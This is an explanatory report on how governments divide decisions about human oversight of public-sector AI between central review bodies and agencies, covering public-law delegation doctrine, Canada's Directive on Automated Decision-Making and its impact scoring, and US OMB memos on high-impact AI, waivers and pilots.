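# Central review bodies and government agencies: who decides on human oversight of public-sector AI

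## The decisions to be divided

Government agencies use computer systems, some of them built on artificial intelligence (AI), to make or support decisions about individual people, such as whether to pay a benefit, issue a visa or open an investigation. Someone has to settle how much of each decision stays with a person. An official might make the final decision using the system's output, monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, or review only the cases that people appeal.

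Two kinds of institution share decisions about human oversight of public-sector AI. The agency is the department or public body that runs the system and answers for its decisions. A central review body sits outside the agency and sets rules for, advises on, approves or inspects AI use across many agencies. Governments divide the work between them in very different ways.

A benefits department that receives claims for income support might use a system that compares each claimant's declared income with payroll records, looks for patterns it has learned from old claims, and flags some claims for refusal. A wrong flag can cost a household its rent money. Such systems are ordinary enough that the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains what Canada's central rules cover, gives as one example software that reviews benefit applications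 and recommends approval or denial to an officer.

### Levels of human involvement

The level of human involvement is how far a person takes part in a decision that an AI system makes or supports. For the benefits department there are three main settings:

- An official decides with the system's advice. The flag appears on a caseworker's screen, the caseworker reads the claim, and the claim fails only if the caseworker refuses it.
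- The system decides and an official can intervene. Refusals go out automatically while a supervisor watches them and can hold one back or switch the system off.
- The system decides and a person looks only at appeals. A claimant who never appeals never has a human being read the claim.

Much of the literature describes these settings by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper on how to choose between them, uses "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave to government lawyers as a UK Supreme Court justice, Sales (2025) prefers "over the loop" for a person who supervises but takes no part in individual cases. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "human in command" for people who determine what a system does at a high level. In the benefits department, that would be the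 director who decides which types of claim the system may flag.

Official categories do not always match these. Canada's "partial automation" covers both a summary that an officer reads before deciding and a final decision that the system makes and an officer then reviews. An agency can also mix levels within one system. The benefits department could let the system pay straightforward claims on its own and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends a similar approach for hard cases. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that a welfare system alert a human operator and, if necessary, hand over control when it encounters conflicting income records or undocumented hardship.

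A caseworker's involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the caseworker has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. Sales proposes a similar legal test: officials should be able to show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. A caseworker who clears flags against a daily target, without seeing the payroll records behind them, would struggle to meet this test. People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it (automation bias). If the caseworker accepts a flag mainly because the system produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as automated in effect, even if the procedure manual describes it differently. The evidence on how often reviewers catch errors is less reassuring than many of the rules assume.

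### Why the agency starts with the authority

In most systems of public law, these decisions initially belong to the agency because of how legislatures write statutes. Miller wrote *A New ‘Machinery of Government’* as the Ombudsman of New South Wales, who investigates complaints about that state's agencies. He explains that when Parliament creates a statutory function, it gives the function to a legal person, which is either a human being or an entity, such as a statutory corporation, that can hold powers and bear responsibility for them. He concludes that nobody can grant or delegate such a function to an automated system.

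The law typically gives decisions on benefits to a minister or the head of the department, who does not read the claims. In the Carltona case of 1943, about property requisitioned in wartime, an English court accepted that officials normally exercise ministers' powers, because public business could not go on otherwise. Under the judgment, reproduced in *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, the official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister must answer for it before Parliament. AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, describes two other ways to divide the work. Ministers can formally delegate decisions where the legislation allows it, or they can rely on their department's advice, since they need not read every document themselves.

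Some statutes limit how these decisions can be divided. Administrative Law Matters, another public law blog, explains that section 351 of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant. The minister must exercise this power personally and lay reasons before Parliament. Officials had been using a departmental manual to turn requests away without referring them to the minister. Two applicants challenged this practice in the High Court in 2023 and won.

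The law is stricter about handing a decision to outsiders. Sales says that a decision-maker named in legislation may not hand the decision to a third body with no statutory authority, or rubber-stamp someone else's advice. Part of the worry is that the named person would shed a responsibility that is properly theirs. They may lawfully take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. So the benefits department may ask an expert committee whether the system's flags are reliable, but it may not let the committee refuse claims unless a statute gives the committee that power.

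The same difficulty arises with machines, where the law is less settled. Sales warns against assuming that the Carltona principle extends from officials to software. He sees little difficulty when an official decides with a system's help. If the official only supervises, or is not involved, the department has to ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) lists this among the unanswered questions of public law in England and Wales, which developed to hold human officials to account.

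Legislatures can settle in advance whether a computer may make a decision, and several have done so for benefits. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make the Secretary of State's decisions. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a set of slides by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, covers Australia's equivalent, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the head's control, and the law attributes each decision to the head. Both statutes let the computer decide but keep a person or office answerable for what it does. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, reports 46 instances of primary legislation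 that authorise automated decisions.

Even with permission of this kind, a benefit system without enough human oversight may still involve an unlawful delegation or a "fettering" of discretion, according to Counsel, the magazine of the bar in England and Wales, which points out that the 1998 Act presumes human responsibility for the computer. An official fetters a discretion by applying a rule so rigidly that they no longer consider the individual case. For example, if the law lets officials relax an income rule for families in hardship, an automatic refusal at a fixed income limit would leave no room for that judgment. Sales thinks it may be unlawful to automate discretionary powers without oversight by the person who holds them, and that AI might have to remain an aid there, for example by raising red flags for a human to examine. However, he acknowledges that courts increasingly value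 consistent application of policy, which software can help to provide.

The authority to decide whether the department may use a flagging system, and with how much human involvement, is separate from the authority to decide a claim and much easier to share. If a central body forbids automatic refusals, the official named in the statute still decides every claim. But if it ordered the department to refuse every flagged claim, it would be deciding those claims itself.

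### Five powers that can move

Five separate powers shape how the benefits department uses its system. Each can stay with the department or go to a central body:

1. Setting the default level of involvement. Somebody writes the rule that holds unless an exception applies, for instance that a caseworker must read every flagged claim before the department refuses it.
2. Rating the system's risk. The agency usually completes an impact assessment, a structured written assessment of what the system may do to people, before use. A central body may accept the agency's rating, comment on it or replace it.
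3. Approving use. Somebody gives the go-ahead for the system to touch real claims, possibly with conditions, such as a trial in one region.
4. Granting waivers. A waiver formally excuses a system from a rule that would otherwise apply. During a surge in claims, the department might want to suspend the caseworker's check for three months. In Canada, two senior officials in the department must first approve a request for an exception, which then goes to a central board.
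5. Checking or stopping the system after launch. An auditor might find that the system flags seasonal workers wrongly because their payroll records arrive late. Finding the fault and ordering the department to switch the system off are different powers, and a body may hold only the power to look.

On the last of these, the Attorney-General's Department quotes a recommendation from the royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The commission asked the government to consider a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. The recommendation does not mention a power to halt them.

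Because the powers interact, a division may give the central body less control than it appears to. If a central rule requires a caseworker only for high-risk systems, and the department rates the risk of its own system, the department can largely choose how much human involvement to have. Agencies have similar freedom under a strict central default if they can waive it for themselves.

A risk rating also depends on whether the assessor measures inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards, or residual risk, which is what remains after them. Suppose the system flags 10,000 claims a year and 5% of the flags are wrong. With nobody checking, the department would wrongly refuse 500 people, which is the inherent risk. If caseworkers catch three in five of the errors, 200 wrongful refusals remain, which is the residual risk. An assessor who uses the residual figure to decide whether the caseworkers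 are necessary could wrongly conclude that they aren't, because their checks have already lowered it to 200. Removing them would return wrongful refusals to 500. The residual figure also relies on an estimate of how well caseworkers catch mistakes, which the department may never have measured.

### How far a review binds

A central body can hold any of the five powers in a stronger or weaker form. For example, if it examines the benefits system and concludes that a caseworker should decide every flagged claim, the strength of its power determines how far that conclusion binds the agency.

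Under advisory review, the department may lawfully decline to follow that conclusion and send out refusals automatically. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had this kind of arrangement in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. Around 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm. The EDPS treats the episode as a case of symbolic oversight.

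Comply or explain is a middle form. The department can still go ahead with automatic refusals, but it must explain, usually in public, why it is not following the advice. Claimants, journalists and members of parliament can then challenge those reasons.

Under binding review, the department must follow the central body's decision. It may need the body's approval before launching a system, have to obey the body's orders once the system is running, or both. For example, a regulator that can order a system shut down after people complain may have had no say in its launch.

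Mandatory referral is a duty to submit a system for review, whether or not the resulting advice is binding. A government could require the benefits department to send its system to a committee but leave it free to ignore the committee's advice. A regulator could also have the power to stop the system even if the department had no duty to show it to anyone. Referral has some value even when the advice isn't binding, because the central body at least learns that the system exists. When Miller wrote, no Australian jurisdiction had a general requirement for agencies to report their use of automated decision tools, and he described this lack of visibility as a substantial barrier to outside scrutiny.

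### The central bodies and the case for each side

Four kinds of central body recur. A treasury secretariat, or a budget office with similar reach, writes rules for the rest of the administration and advises departments on how to follow them. An expert committee, often with members from outside government, examines individual proposals and gives an opinion. A regulator is independent of the agencies it supervises and enforces legislation against them. A defence board of senior officials and military officers examines weapons before the armed forces develop or use them.

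The case for central review is that a body outside the benefits department has no backlog of claims to clear, can hold different agencies to the same standard, and can gather specialists whom no single agency could afford to keep. On consistency, the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) quotes the commission's president on the "siloed approach" that agencies can take without a common framework. Australia has a related problem, because its parliament wrote the automation provisions one at a time and they do not entirely match. In July 2026 the Attorney-General's Department still listed developing a common framework as part of its work. The case for agency control is that the department knows its claimants and its own rules, including unusual cases that a general committee would miss, and can correct a faulty flag without waiting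 for the committee's next meeting. Agency control also keeps responsibility in one place. If the department wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows whom to challenge, and the minister cannot tell parliament that a committee made the choice.

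## Canada: a central rule tied to a risk score

Canada's federal government combines central review and agency control in one instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets administrative rules for the federal government, issued the directive in 2019, and its staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain it. The directive sets the rule on human involvement, and each department scores its own system to find out which part of the rule applies. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Secretariat's running timeline, *Progress on AI in government*. The government amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

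Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 report by members of the Secretariat's policy team, describe the directive as a mandatory instrument that obliges departments to take or avoid specific actions. Mabkhout, in *Directive*, a law-journal article that uses the Canadian text as its example, argues that directives are still not truly binding in law. Both can be right, because the Treasury Board can penalise a department that ignores the rule, although the rule is an order within government and not a statute.

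According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded by its own legislation. The directive also doesn't cover systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them, or software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Each department first judges for itself whether the directive covers a system, and can ask its lawyers or the Secretariat for advice.

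### From answers to a level

The department works out its duties with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page on the questionnaire, sets out when to use it and how the scoring works. For the benefits department, the process would run as follows:

1. At the start of the design phase, a team from the department answers the questions. The Secretariat recommends including people who know the service, the data and the software.
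2. The online tool adds up the points and assigns a level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).
3. The department builds the system and carries out the duties attached to that level.
4. Before launch, the department completes the questionnaire again, to confirm that the answers describe the system it actually built, and publishes the results on the government's open data site.
5. After launch, the department reviews the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

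The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another official whom the head of the department names, answers for all of this.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures the department takes to manage the risk.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
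| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points make up the raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from this score only if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum score. Up to 25% gives Level I, 26% to 50% Level II, 51% to 75% Level III, and 76% or more Level IV.

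Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about what the decision does to people. The level reflects the risk of the whole project, so a severe effect on claimants does not by itself put a system in Level III. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points anywhere else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and land in Level II. No real system would look quite like that, since a system with grave effects on people will usually hold sensitive data too.

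The mitigation score has a similar quirk. A department needs 62 of the 77 points to reach the 80% threshold for the deduction, and 67 points are available for de-risking measures alone. It could therefore qualify without earning any points for consultation.

### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applied until June 2025, attached these duties to the levels:

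| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | Specific points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
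| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check on completion |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |

The deputy head is the senior civil servant who runs the department, so Level III approval stays inside the department, though well above the programme team that wants the system. Only Level IV requires approval from outside the department before launch, and it comes from a committee of ministers, not a technical body. Canada therefore has binding central review at one level out of four.

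At every level, the department must also test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II up, if it refuses a claimant a benefit, it must explain to them how and why it reached that decision.

At Levels III and IV the caseworker must make the final decision, but the 2023 wording does not specify how much thought the decision requires. Bitar and colleagues warn that automation bias can interfere with the caseworker's check. A caseworker who accepts each flag after a glance at the screen might satisfy the rule's wording without being meaningfully involved. The directive's training duty partly addresses this by requiring staff to know enough to review, explain and oversee the system.

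### What changed in 2025

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat summarises the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and greater consistency with other policies. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in the earlier version. The earlier figures come from the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a slide deck for the consultation.

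Unlike the summary, the consultation draft went through the duties level by level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets the old wording beside the proposed wording and leaves the main split unchanged. Systems at Levels I and II could still decide without direct human involvement, and a human would still make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The deputy head would still give approval at Level III, and the Treasury Board at Level IV.

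The draft added several duties at Levels I and II. Level I systems would need a plain-language public notice, which the 2023 text required only from Level II up. Staff at both levels would need training suited to their role, where the 2023 text required nothing at Level I and only documentation at Level II. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme would have to approve systems at both levels, which the 2023 text did not require. People would also take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system's decisions. The Secretariat said it wanted to make clear that humans remain involved even when the system decides. In the benefits department, an official could reverse an automatic refusal, but nobody would have to read the claim before the refusal went out.

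At Levels III and IV, the draft added that people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. This wording comes closer to describing meaningful involvement, because a caseworker who just confirms a flag has not reviewed whether it is accurate. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to correct problems. An override rate close to zero would be a reason to ask whether officials were checking the system's output.

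Some of the draft reached the final text. The Secretariat's current page on the tool, dated May 2026, mentions a duty to approve the assessment at each review and a second reporting requirement, both of which first appeared in the draft. The page also confirms that human involvement still increases with the level. However, the final text is not identical to the draft, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* places the peer review duty in subsection 6.3.7, and the draft had it in 6.3.6. It is therefore safest to treat the new duties for Levels I and II as proposals, although the reference to senior accountability in the Secretariat's summary fits the approval rule well.

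### How a system drops a level

The deduction can change who decides a claim. Suppose the benefits department's flagging system scores 88 of the 169 risk points, or 52%, which puts it just inside Level III.

If the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. A caseworker must make the final decision on every claim, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

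If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of those available, the tool takes 15% (13.2 points) off the raw score. That leaves 74.8 points, or 44% of the maximum, so the system falls to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the department can then send out refusals with no caseworker involved, and it no longer needs the deputy head's approval or has to put staff through training courses. If the 2024 proposal applies, staff still need basic training, the assistant deputy minister must still sign off, and officials must be able to override the system. The department still needs one peer reviewer, and a refused claimant still receives an explanation.

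One mitigation point out of 77 accounts for the difference in outcome, as it would for any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 points. At higher scores, the deduction can remove the need for Treasury Board approval. A system normally reaches Level IV at 129 points, but with the deduction it needs about 152. A system with 145 points would drop from 86% of the maximum to 73% and need only the deputy head's approval.

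Rewarding safeguards is reasonable. A department that tests its data, keeps an audit trail and offers a working appeal route has built a safer system than one that does none of this, and without some reward both would get the same score. But the deduction makes the need for a human check depend on residual risk, which is the problem described earlier with the 10,000 claims. A caseworker might catch a wrong flag on a seasonal worker's claim that good records and privacy controls would not, yet the deduction can remove the duty to have one.

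Some of the mitigation points also seem to reward departments for things they have to do anyway. For example, the questionnaire covers the recourse process, but the directive already requires departments at every level to offer the recourse options that apply. The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures for a given level does not change that level, and that only a new assessment can. A department therefore cannot lower its level informally once the duties start to constrain it, but it can still complete a new assessment with better mitigation answers.

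### Who checks the score

The department answers the questions that determine its risk score, so it influences which central rule applies to it. Officials in US civilian agencies can openly waive a central practice, but a Canadian department with a low enough score doesn't need a waiver because the requirement doesn't apply to it.

The influence need not involve bad faith. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the department earns no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has not studied how a system affects some group of claimants gets a lower risk score than one that has studied it and found a problem. Risk questions are worth a maximum of 2.6 points on average. If the benefits department answered "unknown" to two such questions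 when the true answers carried full points, its score would fall from 88 to about 83, which is 49%, or Level II, even without the deduction.

Several things limit this freedom. The Secretariat wrote the questions and fixed their weights, so a department cannot play down an inconvenient question. The department must provide documentary evidence on request, and privacy officials review the assessment before publication. The department must also publish the results, which lets a journalist or a claimants' group compare the answers with what they know of the service.

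Peer review could be the most useful check, because an outside expert can see how the system works. The fourth review proposed that peer reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. But a department needs a peer reviewer only from Level II up, so if it wrongly scores a system at Level I, it doesn't have to involve the person most likely to notice the error.

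The 2023 text gave the Secretariat no power to replace a department's score with its own. The three tasks of Canada's Chief Information Officer were to issue guidance, maintain the questionnaire and work with other governments. The Secretariat has since written a guide to completing the assessment, which is meant to improve the "consistency and quality" of the answers, according to its wiki page for federal staff, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. That suggests departments had been answering unevenly, but it isn't evidence that any of them had skewed their answers to reach a lower level.

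### The central board that the final text left out

An early version of the Canadian design gave outsiders a much larger role. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a draft checklist for project teams, sent systems at Levels II and III to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board for approval. This central board now hears requests for exceptions to the directive. Level IV systems needed both the board's approval and specific authority from the Treasury Board. Only Level I systems could start without central approval.

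The adopted text dropped the board from all three levels. Level II lost its approval step, Level III approval went to the deputy head, and Level IV kept only the Treasury Board's approval. Under the draft, the benefits department would have had to take its flagging system to the board for central review whether it scored 52% or 44%, although the deduction would have changed some of its other duties. Under the adopted text, the drop from 52% to 44% removes the only approval step, which is the deputy head's.

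The draft checklist was weaker on human involvement, however, because no item required a human to make the final decision at any level. It allowed machine-generated explanations for decisions at Level IV, which suggests that its writers expected some systems at that level to decide for themselves. The adopted directive prohibits systems from doing so at Level IV. Compared with the draft, it sets a stricter central rule on the caseworker's role but provides much less central control over launches.

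This trade makes some sense, because a standing rule applies to every system at Level III or IV without anyone having to convene a board, and departments don't have to wait for approval. But someone has to check the score the rule depends on. A board that saw every system from Level II up would have been well placed to do this, because it could have compared many departments' answers and asked why two similar systems had different scores.

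### What peer review adds

For a Level II or III system, the department can consult a government expert, an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor with relevant expertise, or an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies. At Level IV it needs at least two reviewers, and any government experts among them must come from a short list of specialist bodies such as Statistics Canada. Bitar and colleagues see this as a guard against conflicts of interest because the expertise comes from outside the project. The protection is only partial, since the department picks the reviewer and may also pay for the review.

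Under the 2023 text, the department must consult the expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The text does not require it to follow the expert's advice or explain why it has not. If the expert told the benefits department that its flags were unreliable for seasonal workers, the department could publish that finding and launch the system the next day. Publication puts some pressure on the department, but less than a comply-or-explain rule would.

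Even the duty to publish is fairly recent. Before April 2023, a department could complete a peer review without releasing anything about it, so the public had no assured way to learn what reviewers of the early systems had found. The directive also did not specify when the review had to take place. Bitar and colleagues identified both gaps, and amendments closed them the next year, as the Chief Information Officer told departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

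For a time, the directive also let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of having experts review the system. The fourth review proposed removing this option because the Secretariat thought a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the range of technical and ethical questions the directive was meant to address. For example, reviewers might accept a paper on a matching method without considering whether caseworkers have time to check the matches. In January 2025 the Secretariat released its guide to peer review, partly to make the reviews more consistent.

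### The record on compliance

Few departments published assessments in the early years. Bitar and colleagues counted five in 2022, three years after the directive took effect. They attribute the low number partly to the exclusion of systems from before April 2020 and partly to the pandemic, which diverted staff in many departments. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered. This last explanation is the most troubling because the design relies on departments to come forward. If a department has never heard of the questionnaire, the Secretariat may have no other way of finding out about its system.

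The same report also found that the directive did not make clear when a department had to publish its assessment, and that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. A claimant might therefore have learned of a system only after it had processed their claim. Since the 2023 amendments, departments have had to publish the assessment before launching a system.

The government's compliance framework starts with training and persuasion and can escalate to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. So few assessments had been published that it is hard to tell whether this reflected good compliance or a lack of checking.

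The Secretariat has answered these concerns mostly with more reporting. In response to comments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* pointed to the Management Accountability Framework, the government's tool for assessing how well departments are run. The Secretariat was starting to use it to assess compliance with the directive's transparency rules.

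The fourth review went further, aiming in part to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive, and that the department send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments apply the directive, recommend improvements and publish an annual summary of their reports. The Secretariat now describes its Office of the Chief Information Officer as overseeing departmental compliance, a role that was not in the 2023 text.

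Under this proposal, departments would have to report a system to the Secretariat before it reached the public. This would address the problem of departments that never come forward, at least if they know about the duty to report. But a department would not need the Secretariat's approval or have to wait for an answer, and the report would come from the same official who is responsible for the system. New South Wales, by comparison, sends certain systems to an expert committee for an opinion.

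The review also suggested that the Chief Information Officer define unacceptable uses of automated decision systems for the whole government, regardless of a system's risk score. The Secretariat's examples included police action against a person based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime, and reliance on AI to infer emotions when making a decision without human oversight. A department could still argue that its system did not fit the definition of a banned use. The Secretariat put these examples forward for comment, and its summary of the June 2025 amendments does not mention them.

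It is still hard to judge how often the higher levels apply in practice. The overview of the fourth review gives no count of published assessments, no breakdown by level and no example of a Level IV system, so it gives no sign that the Treasury Board has ever had to decide whether a system could launch. The proposed annual summary could supply those figures if the Secretariat chose to include the levels.

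## United States civilian agencies: central minimum practices, agency waivers

In United States civilian agencies, central safeguards apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for an important decision. Each agency judges for itself whether a system meets that test, instead of scoring it as Canadian departments do. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the executive branch's budget and administration for the president, set these rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. The memo covers executive departments and independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems.

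Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. This makes it easier to see how agencies use their discretion than it is in Canada.

### OMB and the Chief AI Officers

Of the five powers described earlier, OMB keeps only the power to set the default. Agencies rate their own systems, approve them, grant waivers and check them after launch. They send OMB a compliance plan every two years and an inventory every year, and OMB can ask for evidence that they follow the rules.

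An agency's Chief AI Officer handles most of its responsibilities under this arrangement. OMB gave each agency 60 days to name one, who may be an existing official such as the Chief Information Officer. The Chief AI Officer promotes the use of AI across the agency, sets up the process for deciding which uses need safeguards, oversees compliance and grants waivers. In the larger agencies, the officer is also vice-chair, under the deputy secretary, of a governance board that includes the privacy, civil rights and legal offices.

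The officer doesn't have to approve every system. Another official can accept a system's risk by signing its impact assessment, and OMB wants agencies to allow this at the "lowest appropriate level". In the benefits department, that might be the manager of the claims programme. In Canada, by contrast, a Level III system needs the approval of the department's most senior civil servant.

OMB also convenes and chairs a Chief AI Officer Council, where the officers coordinate their work and share templates. The council has no role in approving systems or waivers, and it will end after five years unless OMB extends it.

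### Which uses are high-impact

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on civil rights, access to government services, health and critical infrastructure.

To help agencies apply the definition, OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of immigrants and decisions about federal jobs. The benefits department's flagging system would fall under an entry that covers deciding applications for critical benefits, determining continued eligibility and detecting fraud.

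The presumption is limited because the list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. The benefits department could argue that the caseworker's own reading of the claim is the basis for a refusal, and that the caseworker uses the flag only to decide where to look. According to a footnote in the memo, AI can be part of a process in one of the listed areas without being high-impact. But a decision can have more than one principal basis, and OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

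An "appropriate agency official" can rebut the presumption by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer doesn't have to approve the determination but can reverse it at any time. The memo is inconsistent about how these determinations reach OMB. Under the main text, the officer provides them on request, but under the table of actions at the end, agencies report them directly. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

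### What the oversight rule requires

A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices:

1. testing before launch, under conditions that reflect real use
2. an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
3. monitoring after launch, including periodic human review
4. training for the people who operate the system
5. human oversight, intervention and accountability
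6. human review and appeals for people whom a decision affects
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback

For the fifth practice, OMB asks only for oversight that is "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. It doesn't specify whether an official must make the decision, monitor the system or hear appeals. This makes some sense given the range of uses. OMB's example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, so it can't wait for a person to approve it.

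The US rule also leaves the level of human involvement almost entirely to the agency. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Under the US rule, the benefits department could send out refusals automatically while a supervisor watched them, as long as the department considered this suitable and claimants could appeal to a person. The rule requires an appeal only "when appropriate".

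The training rule comes closest to requiring meaningful involvement, since operators must be able to interpret the output and act on it. But the memo does not require agencies to give operators enough time to review each case, which may be what they lack most. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work with minimal privileges, under continuous monitoring, and report back, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, not decisions on benefits. Still, an agency without the staff to read every case has some room under this rule to decide that supervision is suitable.

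### How a waiver works

The Chief AI Officer can excuse a particular system from one or more of the practices. Suppose a hurricane brings a surge of claims, and the benefits department wants to start using its flagging system before the independent reviewer has finished. Under OMB's rules, the waiver would work as follows:

1. The officer needs one of two grounds. Either following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The department would probably rely on the second.
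2. The officer coordinates with other relevant officials and makes a written determination, based on a risk assessment of this system in this setting. The officer can't delegate the decision to anyone more junior.
3. Within 30 days, the officer reports the scope of the waiver, the justification and the evidence to OMB.
4. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. An agency with no active waivers or determinations must say so publicly.
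5. The officer keeps a central record of the waiver, reassesses it if conditions change significantly, and certifies each year that it is still valid.
6. The officer can revoke the waiver at any time, and must report this to OMB within 30 days as well.

The officer can grant the waiver without OMB's approval, and OMB learns of it afterward. The officer can also recertify it any number of times. In Canada, by contrast, a request for an exception goes to a central board.

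Some agencies have added their own checks. At the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, a request goes to a board of senior leaders as well as to the Chief AI Officer, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026). The Department of Transportation has a committee that advises its Chief AI Officer on whether a use could significantly affect rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*.

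### Pilots and the duty to stop

A pilot is separately exempt from OMB's minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies that it can go ahead. OMB's memo doesn't define how large a pilot can be or how long it can last. People who may interact with the system should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

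The officer must keep a central record of these certifications, but the publication requirement covers only determinations and waivers. An agency can therefore exempt a pilot with less public explanation than a waiver requires.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place for their high-impact uses. An agency must safely stop using the AI if a use does not comply or if the agency finds that it can't properly mitigate the risks. This is the strongest rule in the memo, but the agency decides whether it applies.

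### What changed from the 2024 memo

The Biden administration had set up a similar system in March 2024, with a compliance deadline of 1 December that year. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, covered "rights-impacting" AI, which affected areas such as civil liberties and access to benefits, and "safety-impacting" AI, which affected areas such as human life and critical infrastructure. The 2025 memo replaced M-24-10 and merged the two categories into one.

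| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses presumed to need safeguards | Listed uses where AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | Listed uses where AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Extra time to comply | Up to a year, if OMB agreed | No extension process |
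| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Dropped |
| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Required when appropriate |
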